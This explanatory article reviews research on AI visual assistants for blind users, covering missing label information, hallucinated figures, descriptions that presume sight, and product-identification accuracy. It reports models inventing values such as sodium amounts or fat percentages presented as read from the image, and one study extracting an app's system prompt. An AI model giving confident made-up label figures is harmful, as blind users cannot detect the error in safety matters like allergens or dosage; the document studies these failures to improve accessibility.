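# Where AI visual assistants fail blind users: missing label information and descriptions that presume sight

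## How blind people get answers from a camera, and how information goes missing

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use phone cameras to get information that sighted people get by looking, such as the text on a package, the layout of a room or the colour of a shirt. The user takes a picture, and a person or a program turns it into words. Since 2023 the program has often been a multimodal model, an AI model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in language. A visual assistant is an app that uses such a model to describe what the camera shows and answer questions about it.

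Visual assistants have two weaknesses that a sighted tester can easily overlook. An answer may omit or misstate safety-related text, such as a dose or an allergen warning. It may also be accurate but useless to a blind user because acting on it requires sight.

### From volunteers to multimodal models

In the early services, people answered the questions. VizWiz, a research system from 2010, let a blind user send a photo with a recorded question to sighted crowd workers, who wrote back some time later. Users could ask only one question per photo, and Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Visual Perception* that this made the system a poor fit for anything complicated. Live video removed that limit. Be My Eyes, a Danish company, connects callers with untrained volunteers, and had 6.9 million of them according to its *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023). Aira, a Californian company,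 connects callers with trained, paid assistants.

Microsoft's free app Seeing AI used software instead of a human helper. Its older versions relied on captioning models, which produced a short phrase describing a scene, and on optical character recognition (OCR). OCR finds letters in an image and converts them into text that a phone can read aloud.

How well earlier tools read text depended heavily on the surface. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) report an earlier test of Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud. The products identified every word in printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The same Cornell University group had previously run a diary study of scene descriptions, using an app that imitated Seeing AI and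 ran on Microsoft's captioning models of the time. Only 101 of 316 descriptions (31.96%) "matched how a human would describe a visual scene", and participants rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5. Both sets of results predate multimodal models, and they measure different things, words read in the first study and scenes described in the second.

Be My Eyes launched Be My AI, an automatic alternative to its volunteers, in September 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4. The app moved to GPT-4o in May 2024, according to the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB). Its current model is harder to establish because Be My Eyes' help page, *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, names OpenAI's GPT but gives no version. A 2024 test of GPT-4o is therefore decent evidence of what Be My AI's users encountered then, but weaker evidence of what they encounter now. Microsoft added generative features to Seeing AI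 in late 2023, but its product page, *Seeing AI*, doesn't name a model.

Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reported in May that Aira employs a few hundred human agents and has worked with Google DeepMind on models that can do some of the same work. Aira's chief executive, Troy Otillio, said AI still could not, for example, tell how many stairs were left in a staircase. The company also offers Access AI, which immediately describes a photo and, according to Aira's App Store listing, lets the user "verify with a human".

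All of these assistants are made for blind users. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but many blind people use it for the same jobs. It runs on OpenAI's own models, which change every few months. The default in June 2026 was GPT-5.5 Instant, as Mirchandani reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (2026), and OpenAI has released newer models since. Spoken conversation moved to a separate family of models, GPT-Live, in July, according to Barlow's *I've heard ChatGPT's new voice mode that's rolling out today* (2026).

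The two kinds of product are becoming harder to tell apart. In October 2026 Google added Guided Vision, a mode for BLV users, to Gemini Live, the spoken version of its general-purpose assistant. The same month, Envision's letter *All we had, as far as we could* (2026) announced that development of its blind-focused app, which had reached nearly a million people, would stop on 31 December unless the makers found a partner. The letter urges blind users to keep pushing for the tools everyone uses to work for them too. If more blind users end up using general-purpose products, it will matter more that sighted users have shaped how those products behave.

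### From photo to spoken answer

Suppose a man on a low-salt diet is holding a can of tomato soup and wants to know how much sodium a serving contains. The nutrition panel on the back lists 480 mg.

He opens Be My AI and photographs the can. The app sends the photo to OpenAI, whose model returns a default description, the one given before the user asks anything. It might mention a red can of tomato soup on a wooden counter, with a picture of a steaming bowl on the label. His screen reader, software that reads aloud the words and buttons on a display, speaks the description. iPhones come with a screen reader named VoiceOver, and Android phones have TalkBack. He then taps "Ask more", enters his question about sodium, and hears the reply. If the reply does not help, he can add another photo or call a volunteer.

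A long reply takes more time for a blind user than for a sighted one, who can skim. According to Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI*, the app shows a reply only when the whole text is ready, to suit screen readers, so a longer reply means a longer wait and then more to listen to. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep default descriptions short, but in shortening them they also decide, in effect, what to leave out. As of December 2023, Seeing AI gave a brief summary first and a much fuller description behind a "more info" button, according to Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android*. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used GPT-4o in VisionPal, the app for their 2026 diary study, and instructed it to write a single sentence, leave out anything "obvious to a blind person" and favour what would probably be useful. They wanted brief descriptions partly so that participants would ask questions.

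Xie and colleagues interviewed 14 Be My AI users. Some recalled getting a general description of the scene when they wanted one specific thing, and having to ask a series of follow-up questions to get it. Interviews like these can show that this happens, but not how often.

Be My Eyes tells users not to use Be My AI for scanning medicines, reading dosages or "other safety issues". For someone with a heart condition, reading a sodium figure arguably falls under that warning. But participants in the 2026 Cornell study used a visual assistant to identify medications, confirm dosages and check food for allergens, even though the researchers had asked them not to base critical decisions on the app alone.

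### Four ways to lose the sodium figure

The simplest reason the man may never get the 480 mg figure is that the nutrition panel is not in his photo. He photographed the front of the can because he cannot feel where the panel is on the smooth surface. The best available reply is that the panel is out of view and that he should turn the can. Be My AI is supposed to request another picture in such cases, and Be My Eyes also suggests that users check by asking whether a particular item is visible.

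He turns the can and tries again. The panel is now in the picture, but it is illegible because the print curves around the side, the lamp causes glare, or his hand moved. Blur and low light are common in photos by BLV users, and they make errors more likely. When a panel is illegible, the model should abstain, meaning decline to answer, and preferably give a reason he can do something about. Models do not reliably abstain when they should. In the VisionPal diaries, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that GPT-4o (August 2024 version) withheld some text because it classed the content as sensitive, yet gave confident-sounding answers about unreadable text.

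Even a sharp, well-framed photo of the panel may not get the user the figure. The default description may give the brand and flavour and mention that a nutrition label is visible, but leave out what the label says. This loss is the easiest to repair if the user knows what to ask. One VisionPal participant had to ask a follow-up question to learn how many grams of sugar a serving contained, and another compared getting all the information out of the app to "pulling teeth". The man with the soup can ask about sodium because he knows that cans list it. He would have no reason to ask about text he doesn't expect, such as a new allergen warning on a product he has bought for years.

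Finally, the assistant may give him a number that did not come from the can, and so seem the most helpful of all without having read the label. Canned soup tends to be salty, and a model trained on a lot of text about food can produce a typical value, such as 890 mg, with no nutrition panel in view. This can happen with any of the photos described so far, including the sharp one.

The terms for these outcomes overlap, which matters when reading the research. An omission is information the user needs that the answer does not contain, whatever the cause. All four cases involve an omission, since the man never hears "480". A hallucination is a statement presented as seen in the image that the image does not support. The 890 mg is a hallucination because the panel is out of frame, and it would still be one if the can happened to contain 890 mg. A misreading, by contrast, starts from real print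 but gets a character wrong, such as reading 480 as 430.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues count misreading and invention together. They define a hallucination as information without matching visual evidence, and in their worked example they count a misread aeroplane seat number as one. This is reasonable for measuring how often users receive false information, but the resulting rates do not separate misreadings from answers given without reading. The distinction matters for remedies because a closer photo may well fix a misreading, while a model that is guessing could keep guessing from a better picture. Covering the panel and repeating the question would help to tell the two apart, because a model that still gives a figure can answer without reading.

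A common way of scoring descriptions ignores omissions. On the Cornell group's scale for default descriptions, any description without hallucinations earns the top mark of 3. "A can of soup" would therefore earn a 3 even though it leaves out every number on the label.

A blind user is more likely to notice a missing answer than a wrong one. If he asks about sodium and the reply is about tomatoes, he knows that something is missing. But if the label lists 480 mg and the reply is "890 mg", he can't tell from the reply that the number is wrong. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, cite an experiment in which 20 blind and low-vision people rated answers from six multimodal models. The raters tended to find long answers plausible whether or not they were correct.

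### Answers that presume sight

A sighted assumption is wording or advice that only a sighted person can use, given without mentioning that it requires sight. "Ask a sighted person to check the panel" is not a sighted assumption, because the need for sight is explicit and a blind user can follow the advice.

The crudest way to presume sight is to tell the user to look. Asked about the soup, a model might reply that sodium varies by brand and that the exact amount is on the back of the can. This is true, and would be sensible advice for most people who ask a general-purpose assistant about soup, but the man opened the app because he cannot read the can. The assumption that he can see also hides an omission, because the reply sounds like an answer but leaves out the amount of sodium.

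Directions can presume sight in less obvious ways. "The nutrition panel is at the lower left of the image" is an image-frame reference, which gives a location relative to the photo. A blind user who cannot see the screen does not know where the photo's edges fall on the can. If he held the phone sideways, the left of the photo may not even be on his left. He could use "turn the can a quarter turn to your left", because he can feel the can and knows which way he is facing. He could also follow the spoken directions in Guided Vision without seeing the frame. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, lists panning right, tilting down and stepping back among them.

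The remaining way a description can presume sight is through its choice of details. Even without any visual instructions, it can consist of what sighted people find notable, such as the steam over the painted bowl or the old-fashioned lettering. Xie and colleagues note that earlier studies relied on sighted volunteers to decide what descriptions for blind people should contain. When Stangl and colleagues asked blind people, preferences varied with the setting (hair colour mattered on dating websites, for instance), and follow-up work found that they also depended on the user's goal. If a one-sentence description of the soup can is mostly about the bowl, it has little room for the missing sodium figure.

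Some blind users want to know how things look. One participant in the 2026 Cornell study, who makes clay sculptures, used VisionPal in his studio to learn how a sighted person would interpret his pieces, and others asked about the colour of a shirt. Mentioning the painted bowl is a problem only when it takes the place of something the user needed more. This makes the choice of details much harder to study than the other forms. A researcher can search transcripts for "look at" or "top left", but must know what the user was trying to do to judge whether a detail was the wrong one.

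## Naming products from photos taken by blind people

Judging whether a description includes the right details requires knowing what the user wanted. It is easier to check whether an assistant named a product correctly, because the answer is printed on the package. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this more basic ability. They surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about identifying products with AI, then gave four multimodal models 1,859 photos that blind people had taken of food, medicine and household goods. The best model named nearly every product in the good photos and about three-quarters of those in the poor ones.

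### What users wanted to know

The survey ran in March 2025. All respondents lived in the United States, used a screen reader and regularly used at least one AI tool to describe images. The researchers recruited them partly through mailing lists of the National Federation of the Blind and the AFB, and more than 80% had a bachelor's degree. This sample may over-represent people comfortable with the technology. Sixty-six respondents used Be My AI to identify products, 60 used Seeing AI and 33 used ChatGPT.

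Fifty-nine of the 86 said they would usually or almost always rely on AI alone to read a food label. Thirty-nine said the same about medication labels, even though several apps warn against that use, and 32 said so about allergen information. Privacy may partly explain why more people would rely on AI for medication labels than for allergens, since 48 preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, and some found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger. When safety mattered most, 46 leaned towards a sighted helper.

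Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. Most respondents needed two or three photos, and some had particular trouble with rounded bottles. On a four-point scale of how much each flaw harms a caption, respondents rated framing 3.54 on average, blur 3.50 and rotation 3.13. Fifteen people were unsure about rotation, perhaps because a can feels much the same upside down as it does the right way up.

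They reported that the most frequent error was an accurate caption that lacked critical information. It averaged 3.82 on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently), compared with 3.24 for inaccurate captions and 2.66 for completely made-up ones. The missing details were often brands, varieties and ingredients. One person wanted to know whether a package held pork chops or neck bones and was told only that it was meat. Another was wrongly told that a can of pears was peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, so the opposite mistake could have put him in danger.

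### The photos and their flaws

The photos came from users of the crowd-worker service VizWiz. For *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020) collected five captions for each of 39,181 such photos. For *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) then asked five crowd workers per photo to select its flaws from a list. Workers were to select blur if the image was blurry, framing if parts of necessary items were missing, and rotation if the image needed turning for proper viewing. Framing requires the most judgment of the three, since the worker has to guess which items the photographer needed.

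Chiu and colleagues accepted a label if at least two of the five workers chose it. By that rule, 55.6% of the photos had a framing problem, 41.0% were blurred and 17.5% needed rotating. About 5% were too bright and about 6% were too dark.

Garg and colleagues applied stricter rules to 23,431 of these photos. They kept only photos that contained text and that at least three of the five workers had been able to caption, which excluded the worst photos. A photo counted as good if at least four workers reported no flaws and no more than one reported any particular flaw. It counted as poor if at least four reported the same flaw. The researchers then checked the photos by hand and discarded those that showed no product, several products or a product they could not identify with certainty. That left 729 good photos and 1,130 poor ones, 670 of which had more than one flaw.

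These rules exclude photos with a mild or disputed flaw from both groups. The test therefore compares clean photos with plainly flawed ones, so neither score estimates how often an ordinary user gets a right answer. The photos date from 2020 or earlier. Phone cameras have improved since, and some apps now help the user aim. But the photos have been public for years, and if any of the models were trained on them, the scores would be inflated.

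### What counted as correct

Four researchers labelled each photo with the product type, brand and variety, for example "kidney beans", "Great Value" and "light red". A second researcher checked every label. The team then captioned every photo with two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two models that anyone can download and run, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B.

The researchers coded all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one or whether the photo was good. A caption passed only if it got all the labelled details right. They allowed small spelling mistakes and synonyms such as "soda" for "soft drink", but "grilled chicken" failed if the package said "fried chicken". On a practice set of 200 captions, their agreement was 0.859 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

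This took a lot of work. Automatic scores for captions already exist, but most of them compare the model's caption with reference captions written by people. If the reference is "a can of sliced peaches in syrup on a kitchen counter" and the model writes "pears" instead of "peaches", ten of the eleven words match. A score based on word overlap will be high, even though the wrong word is the one that matters to someone with an allergy. "Tinned peach slices" would be a safe answer, but it has no words in common with the reference.

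*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) documented the problem for three common scores, METEOR, SPICE and CIDEr. A caption with enough correct words could score well on any of them even if it named an object that was not in the image. Comparing meaning instead of exact words does not reliably solve this. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) found that BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, rated random but well-written captions above captions with half their words replaced. Scores that also use the image do better. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a test for hallucinated objects, they ranked the original caption higher roughly 10 to 12 percentage points more often than CIDEr did. But Garg and colleagues, who wanted to study degraded photos, point out that such photos can distort these scores too.

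A caption that leaves out critical information can also pass because the reference caption may leave it out too. Gurari and colleagues told their crowd workers to summarise important text and not to use all the specific phrases visible in the image. One of the resulting captions begins "A hand holding a can of Ravioli over a counter". A model that omitted the brand and the words "low sodium" would not be penalised when compared with that caption.

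### Accuracy on good and poor photos

| Model | Good photos (729) | Poor photos (1,130) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 therefore failed on about one good photo in 67 and one poor photo in four. The good photos matter because blind people took those too. The commercial models had clearly learned to recognize the products, but on the poor photos they lacked enough visual evidence or the ability to use it. Most sighted crowd workers had managed to caption the same pictures, though Garg and colleagues found that only some of those captions identified the product correctly.

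An earlier manuscript of the paper breaks the results down by flaw, and its overall rates are within half a percentage point of the published ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 89.1% of photos whose only flaw was rotation, 84.0% of those with only a framing problem and 78.3% of those with only blur. On photos with more than one flaw, GPT-4.1 was right 69.3% of the time and Molmo 27.9%.

GPT-4.1 correctly identified a can of light red kidney beans in a blurred photo, but Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama tomato soup, and Molmo turkey chili. When the brand name on a box of Sprite Zero cans was out of frame, GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three said Pepsi.

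Other failures were much milder. Llama recognised a box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends as Lemonhead candy but left out "chewy" and "& Friends", and the coders marked it wrong. Given a blurred photo of a Yoplait yogurt, GPT-4.1 responded that the brand and variety were not identifiable. The coders marked this wrong too, although it is close to what a user would want from an assistant that can't read the package. GPT-4.1 failed on 25.1% of poor photos, but that figure combines invented products, missing details and at least some honest admissions that the product couldn't be identified, so it is not a hallucination rate.

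The prompt makes the mixture harder to interpret because it instructed the models to give the brand and variety without mentioning blur or saying that an object was only partly visible. The test therefore shows how well the models identified products when pushed to answer, but gives little evidence of how often they would have asked for a better picture.

### What each flaw does to the odds

Flaws often occur together, so comparing averages cannot show how much each contributes. Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. In this model, each flaw multiplies the odds (the number of correct answers for each incorrect one) by a fixed amount. For this analysis, the researchers counted a flaw as present if at least two crowd workers had reported it.

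In the published version, blur cuts the odds of a correct answer by 88.3%, framing problems by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. (The earlier manuscript has 87.8%, 83.7% and 80%.) These percentages are reductions in odds, not drops in accuracy.

The regression's baseline is GPT-4.1 captioning a photo with none of the three flaws, no rounded label and no text panel. The intercept, 3.6402, is the logarithm of the baseline odds. Its exponential is about 38.1, so the model is right about 38.1 times for every time it is wrong, a probability of 97.4% (38.1/39.1). The coefficient for blur is −2.1414, and its exponential is 0.117, so blur cuts the odds by 88.3%. That leaves odds of about 4.48, a probability of 81.7% (4.48/5.48). Blur thus lowers the estimated chance of a correct answer by about 16 percentage points.

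The same percentage cut in the odds of a correct answer can lower accuracy by different amounts, depending on how accurate the model was to begin with. The researchers also ran a separate regression for each model, and in those, blur cut GPT-4.1's odds by 93.8% and Llama's by 84.3%. Yet GPT-4.1's estimated accuracy fell less, from 98.4% to 79.0%, while Llama's fell from 85.7% to 48.4%.

Blur and bad framing together do less harm than their separate effects would suggest. If the reductions for each in GPT-4.1's regression simply multiplied, GPT-4.1 would have a 24% chance of being right on a photo with both. The regression includes a term for the combination, which raises the estimate to 70%, close to the 71.5% that GPT-4.1 achieved on photos with just those two flaws. A likely explanation is that cutting off part of the brand does little further harm if blur has already made it illegible.

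The models had different weak points. Blur was worst for GPT-4.1 and Llama, while framing was slightly worse than blur for Gemini. Molmo suffered most from rotation, which cut its odds by 91.5%. Rotation can also cause errors in newer models on other material. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on scientific figures and found that rotation was the most damaging change to the image, mainly because the models left things out or referred to the wrong labels. Scientific figures differ from product photos, but developers probably shouldn't dismiss rotation because it came last in the product study.

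### Curved packages and text panels

A rounded label, such as the one on a can, had no significant effect on naming by itself. In the manuscript's breakdown, GPT-4.1 named 98.5% of the products with rounded labels in good photos, against 98.3% of those with neither a rounded label nor a text panel. Seeing AI and OrCam had missed most words on curved surfaces, but they used older technology and were tested on reading words rather than naming products. The words that disappear around the side of a can are the small ones. The brand name is usually large and faces the front, and a model can often recognise it from a fragment or from the can's colours.

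Text panels, such as nutrition labels, cut the odds of naming the product correctly by 43.5%. Applied to the same GPT-4.1 baseline, that is a small drop in the chance of a correct answer when the photo is otherwise clear, from 97.4% to about 95.6%. The researchers suspect that models rely too heavily on visible text. Molmo, for instance, labelled a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic, apparently because it read the word "organics" and ignored the carton's design.

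In badly framed photos, however, a panel could help identify the product. If the logo is out of view, a line of text describing the frozen meal inside may be the best clue left.

Photos of a panel on a rounded package are closest to the case of the man with the soup can, but only nine of the good photos showed one. GPT-4.1 named all nine products, and each of the other models named seven. Two mistakes in nine are too few to show that the combination is especially difficult. In the poor group, GPT-4.1 named the product in 31 of 40 such photos (77.5%), slightly above its overall rate for poor photos.

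### Reading the panel is a harder task

None of these figures measures how often a model reads the nutrition facts correctly, because the model only had to name the product, such as "Campbell's tomato soup." Garg and colleagues wanted to cover more of what users asked for, but they could not reliably code ingredient lists or expiry dates from the photos. Part of the difficulty is legibility. They cite an earlier study by Davis and colleagues in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medication packaging were legible.

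Their own examples include captions that were marked correct despite unreliable numbers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini both passed on the same photo of Honey Nut Cheerios, although GPT-4.1 gave the net weight as 595 g and Gemini as 481 g. Both also passed on a photo of Mucinex, a medicine for chest congestion, although GPT-4.1 gave the number of tablets as 14 and Gemini as 10. At least one number in each pair must be wrong. Fat content did count for a tray of ground beef, because it was part of the variety. The label clearly showed 10%, but GPT-4.1 and Molmo gave 7% and Gemini gave 4%.

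Research outside accessibility also suggests that identifying a product is easier than extracting its numbers. Nagayi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Conservative OCR-Enabled Workflow for R214 Sodium Screening*, used package photos to check South African foods against legal sodium limits. Trained staff took an average of 8.9 photos per product. Two automated methods agreed on the regulatory category of 93.9% of the 442 products, but the main method, which used OCR to read the panels, produced a sodium value fit for automatic comparison for only 207 of them (47%). This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because both methods used the same model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to identify the products, which makes agreement more likely, and because the researchers set aside any sodium value whose units or basis were unclear. Even so, the main method failed to produce a usable value for more than half of the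 products, although people who could see the panels had taken the photos carefully.

All four models in the product study have newer successors, which may well name more of the products in poor photos, but small print is still difficult for recent models. *Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and others on video frames of packages and other household objects. Paid participants filmed each object while walking backwards, so that its text shrank from frame to frame. Accuracy began to fall when the letters were less than about 20 pixels high, whereas most models could read clean, computer-generated text down to about 5 pixels. Tang and Shin allowed each model only one quick pass. Letting models zoom in and reason improves the results substantially but takes one to seven minutes per image, which is a long wait for someone holding a product. Tang and Shin also examined where two small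 Qwen3-VL models directed their attention when the text was tiny. Both tended to skip the fine print and focus on the largest words, which on most packages are the name of the product.

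## Descriptions that leave out the nutrition facts a user wants

Even a model that could read every word on a package would have to select which words to include, and it produces a default description without a question from the user to guide that selection. One person photographs a can of soup to find out how to heat it, and another to find out how much sodium it contains. If their photos look alike, they will get much the same description, which can be accurate in every detail and still leave out the information each of them wanted.

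### What the app tells the model

Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, got Be My AI to output its system prompt, the standing instructions that the app gives its model. The text they obtained ends by introducing the first picture and telling the model to describe it, without saying what the user is trying to do. It also tells the model to transcribe text word for word if the user asks, which suggests that the model can leave out small print until then. The model may have reproduced its instructions imperfectly, and Be My Eyes may have changed them since, but the text is consistent with some users' complaints to Xie and colleagues about general descriptions.

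The researchers tried using earlier users' questions to guess what the current user would ask. In their main example, a user had photographed a product and asked how much sodium it contained. The model received only the photo and questions that other people had asked about similar photos. Its description mentioned that no nutritional information was visible. The user would still not have the sodium figure, but would know that this photo could not provide it.

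### Why it helps to hear that something is missing

If a description of the soup can does not mention a nutrition panel, the man holding it cannot tell whether to turn the can or ask a follow-up question. If he hears that no nutritional information is visible, he knows to turn the can instead of asking about a photo that does not contain the answer. He would also have reason to doubt any sodium figure the app later gave from the same photo.

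More than a decade ago, human helpers were already telling blind users what was missing from their photos. *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People* (Brady, Morris and colleagues, 2013) describes a VizWiz user who photographed a boxed meal and asked how to cook it. Crowd workers replied that the box was mostly out of frame to the right and that the instructions were probably on the other side. Each reply came quickly, but the user needed more than ten minutes and several photos to get the instructions. A default description that mentioned the missing instructions could remove one exchange, though the user would still have to find the right side and photograph it.

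Telling a user only that something is missing may not be enough. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026), five blind or low-vision people built their own camera tools by describing them to an AI coding agent. One of them, who is totally blind, made a card reader that kept announcing "No Card Detected". She asked the agent to add five to ten words about what the camera saw instead of a card, so that she could adjust her aim. She then read in the agent's notes that the tool was looking for a short list of card types, and suspected that this was why it found so few cards. If she was right, the message had led her to adjust her aim when the software was at fault.

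A description also cannot list everything that a photo does not show. In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), blind and low vision raters found GPT-4V's frequent remarks about blurry photos repetitive, except when the remarks explained why it could not answer. The app has to guess which missing details the user cares about, and it can use past questions to do so. If a photo of a soup can does not show the nutrition facts, the app should mention that, because people who photograph food ask about them.

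When current models report that something is missing, they are usually right, but they often fail to detect that it is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited one essential part, such as the spout of a kettle, out of each of 452 pictures of ordinary objects. In October 2026 they asked nine models whether the part was visible. The models answered "not visible" for only 40% to 70% of the edited pictures and for at most 5.8% of the originals. Since the test had equal numbers of edited and original pictures, 90% to 99.6% of "not visible" answers were correct, depending on the model.

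Those percentages may not carry over to labels. A model has less reason to assume a nutrition panel from the front of a can than a spout from a kettle, because kettles nearly always have spouts. The researchers also named the part in their question, while a default description has to mention the panel without being asked. Still, the pattern suggests that a user who hears that the panel is out of view has good reason to turn the can, and one who hears nothing about it should not assume it is in the picture.

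### From old questions to a new description

The past questions came from VizWiz-LF, a dataset that Huh and colleagues built from 600 VizWiz photos and the questions users had asked about them. It has 150 questions of each of four types: identifying something, describing it, reading text, and everything else. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues randomly set aside 100 entries for testing and kept the other 500 as a store of past questions. After they removed entries with unsuitable questions, such as one about which ocean has the most hurricanes, 92 test entries and 491 stored ones remained.

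The system finds similar photos using Cohere's Embed v4, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should get similar embeddings. The system compares two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. For each new photo, it finds the four stored photos with the highest similarity and takes the questions that came with them.

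The system then gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (the June 2025 release) the new photo, the four questions, and a lightly edited copy of Be My AI's instructions. Gemini does not receive the old photos or their answers. The prompt explains that users asked these questions about similar pictures, and tells the model to treat them as a guide to what matters but ignore them if they conflict with the new picture.

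One test photo showed a tube of TRESemmé hair cream. Of the four retrieved questions, two were "What is this?", one asked what was in a bottle, and one asked for the usage instructions on a shampoo bottle. With these questions, Gemini named the cream, gave the tube's size and added that the usage instructions were not visible. Without them, it mentioned the light-coloured surface under the tube and copied promotional text such as "controls frizz".

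Only the shampoo question is likely to have prompted the remark about instructions. "What is this?" adds nothing to what the model would assume by default, and Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* that it was the most common question in the much larger collection from which VizWiz-LF comes. With four questions per photo, the system often depends on one of them being specific.

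### What the 92 comparisons found

For comparison, Gemini also described each test photo without any past questions, still with instructions to be brief and prioritise what the user most likely needed. Three researchers judged the descriptions against the question the user had actually asked. All three labelled the first 30 pairs independently and met to agree on criteria, and two of them labelled the other 62.

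| | With past questions | Ordinary description |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the user's question | 70 of 92 (76.1%) | 58 of 92 (63.0%) |
| Preferred by the researchers | 50 of 92 (54.3%) | 19 of 92 (20.7%) |

In the remaining 23 comparisons (25.0%), the researchers preferred neither description.

In their abstract, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues present the 76.1% as the share of cases in which the system anticipated and answered the user's question. But the ordinary description also answered the question in 57 of those 70 cases, and questions like "What is this?" are often easy to answer. Both descriptions failed in 21 cases. By subtraction, the past questions turned a failure into a success 13 times and did the reverse once. (The paper gives 14 and none, which does not fit its own totals, and the percentages in its introduction do not match its tables.) If the past questions made no difference,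 a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time, by an exact McNemar test. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it is only about 13 percentage points.

Among the 69 pairs where the researchers had a preference, they chose the description with past questions 50 times (72%). An exact binomial test against half gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The same test on all 92 pairs gives 0.47, but half is the wrong comparison there because the researchers could also choose neither description. They liked that the descriptions with past questions covered expiry dates, cooking instructions and nutritional information. They chose the ordinary description for its broader context, which sometimes included problems with the photo.

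These tests cannot correct for biased judges. The researchers were assessing their own system, and they do not mention hiding which description came from which version. Hiding this would have been difficult, since a remark about missing instructions could reveal the version. They also recruited no BLV participants. Huh and colleagues found that BLV raters judged extra details less relevant than sighted raters did, so blind users might have liked the more targeted descriptions even better, or might have wanted different details. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 2024) reports that its 12 BLV participants frequently preferred descriptions of web images that drew on the surrounding page. That is encouraging, but a web page probably provides more information about why an image matters than strangers' questions provide about why a can of soup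 does.

The 70 successes do not mean that 70 users would have got the fact they wanted. Crowd workers had marked 38% of the questions in VizWiz-LF as unanswerable from the photo. If the test set was typical, about 35 of its 92 questions were unanswerable, and a description could answer the other 57. The researchers probably counted some descriptions as answering the question when they said the information was not visible, as the sodium example suggests. They may also have disagreed with the crowd workers about what was answerable, since expert describers answered 99 of the 230 questions marked unanswerable. Counting a statement that information is not visible as a success is reasonable for a study of anticipation. Other scoring schemes overlook such statements. *VIABLE* (2026), for example, treats an omission as a failure only if the missing information is visible in the image.

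A description can also cover the right subject and still give the wrong answer. For one photo of a temperature setting, the correct figure was 75 degrees, but the description made with past questions gave about 77 and the ordinary one gave 73.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on finding similar photos. The researchers did not try a fixed instruction, such as telling the model to mention whether a food's nutrition panel is in view. Such an instruction might achieve much of what the retrieval system does, at lower cost. When Huh and colleagues instructed an earlier Gemini model to decline questions it could not answer from the photo, it declined 51% of the unanswerable questions instead of 14%.

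### The rare question about an allergen

A system that learns from past questions will favour common ones, but the most serious questions may be rare. Brady and colleagues classified 1,000 VizWiz questions. Food or drink was the main subject of 28% of the photos, but only about eight questions asked the helper to identify a medicine, and the categories do not include allergens. If one in every hundred questions about packaged food concerned an allergen, and retrieving four questions were like drawing them at random, at least one of the four would concern an allergen about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). The system also weights all retrieved questions equally, so a question about peanuts would count no more than "What is this?"

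Before releasing the VizWiz collection, Gurari and colleagues removed questions whose photos could expose someone's identity, such as photos of prescriptions. A system trained on the public data therefore learns from fewer questions about prescription labels than blind people ask.

People's questions also change with experience. Brady and colleagues found that among the 25 most active VizWiz users, requests to read text rose from 4% of sampled questions in the users' first week to 46% in their most recent week. A set of questions mostly from newcomers would understate how much regular users want from a label. VizWiz-LF partly offsets this because a quarter of its questions are about reading, compared with 17% in Brady and colleagues' general sample.

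Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest building a separate store for each user from that user's own questions. This would suit someone with a peanut allergy who asks about peanuts every week, but it would not help a new user or someone buying food for an allergic guest. A fixed rule is safer for them. Whenever the photo shows packaged food, the description could mention any allergen warning in view and whether the ingredient list is visible. Past questions could then determine what else to include. They are not enough on their own, but they are still useful, since an ordinary description can also leave out the allergen.

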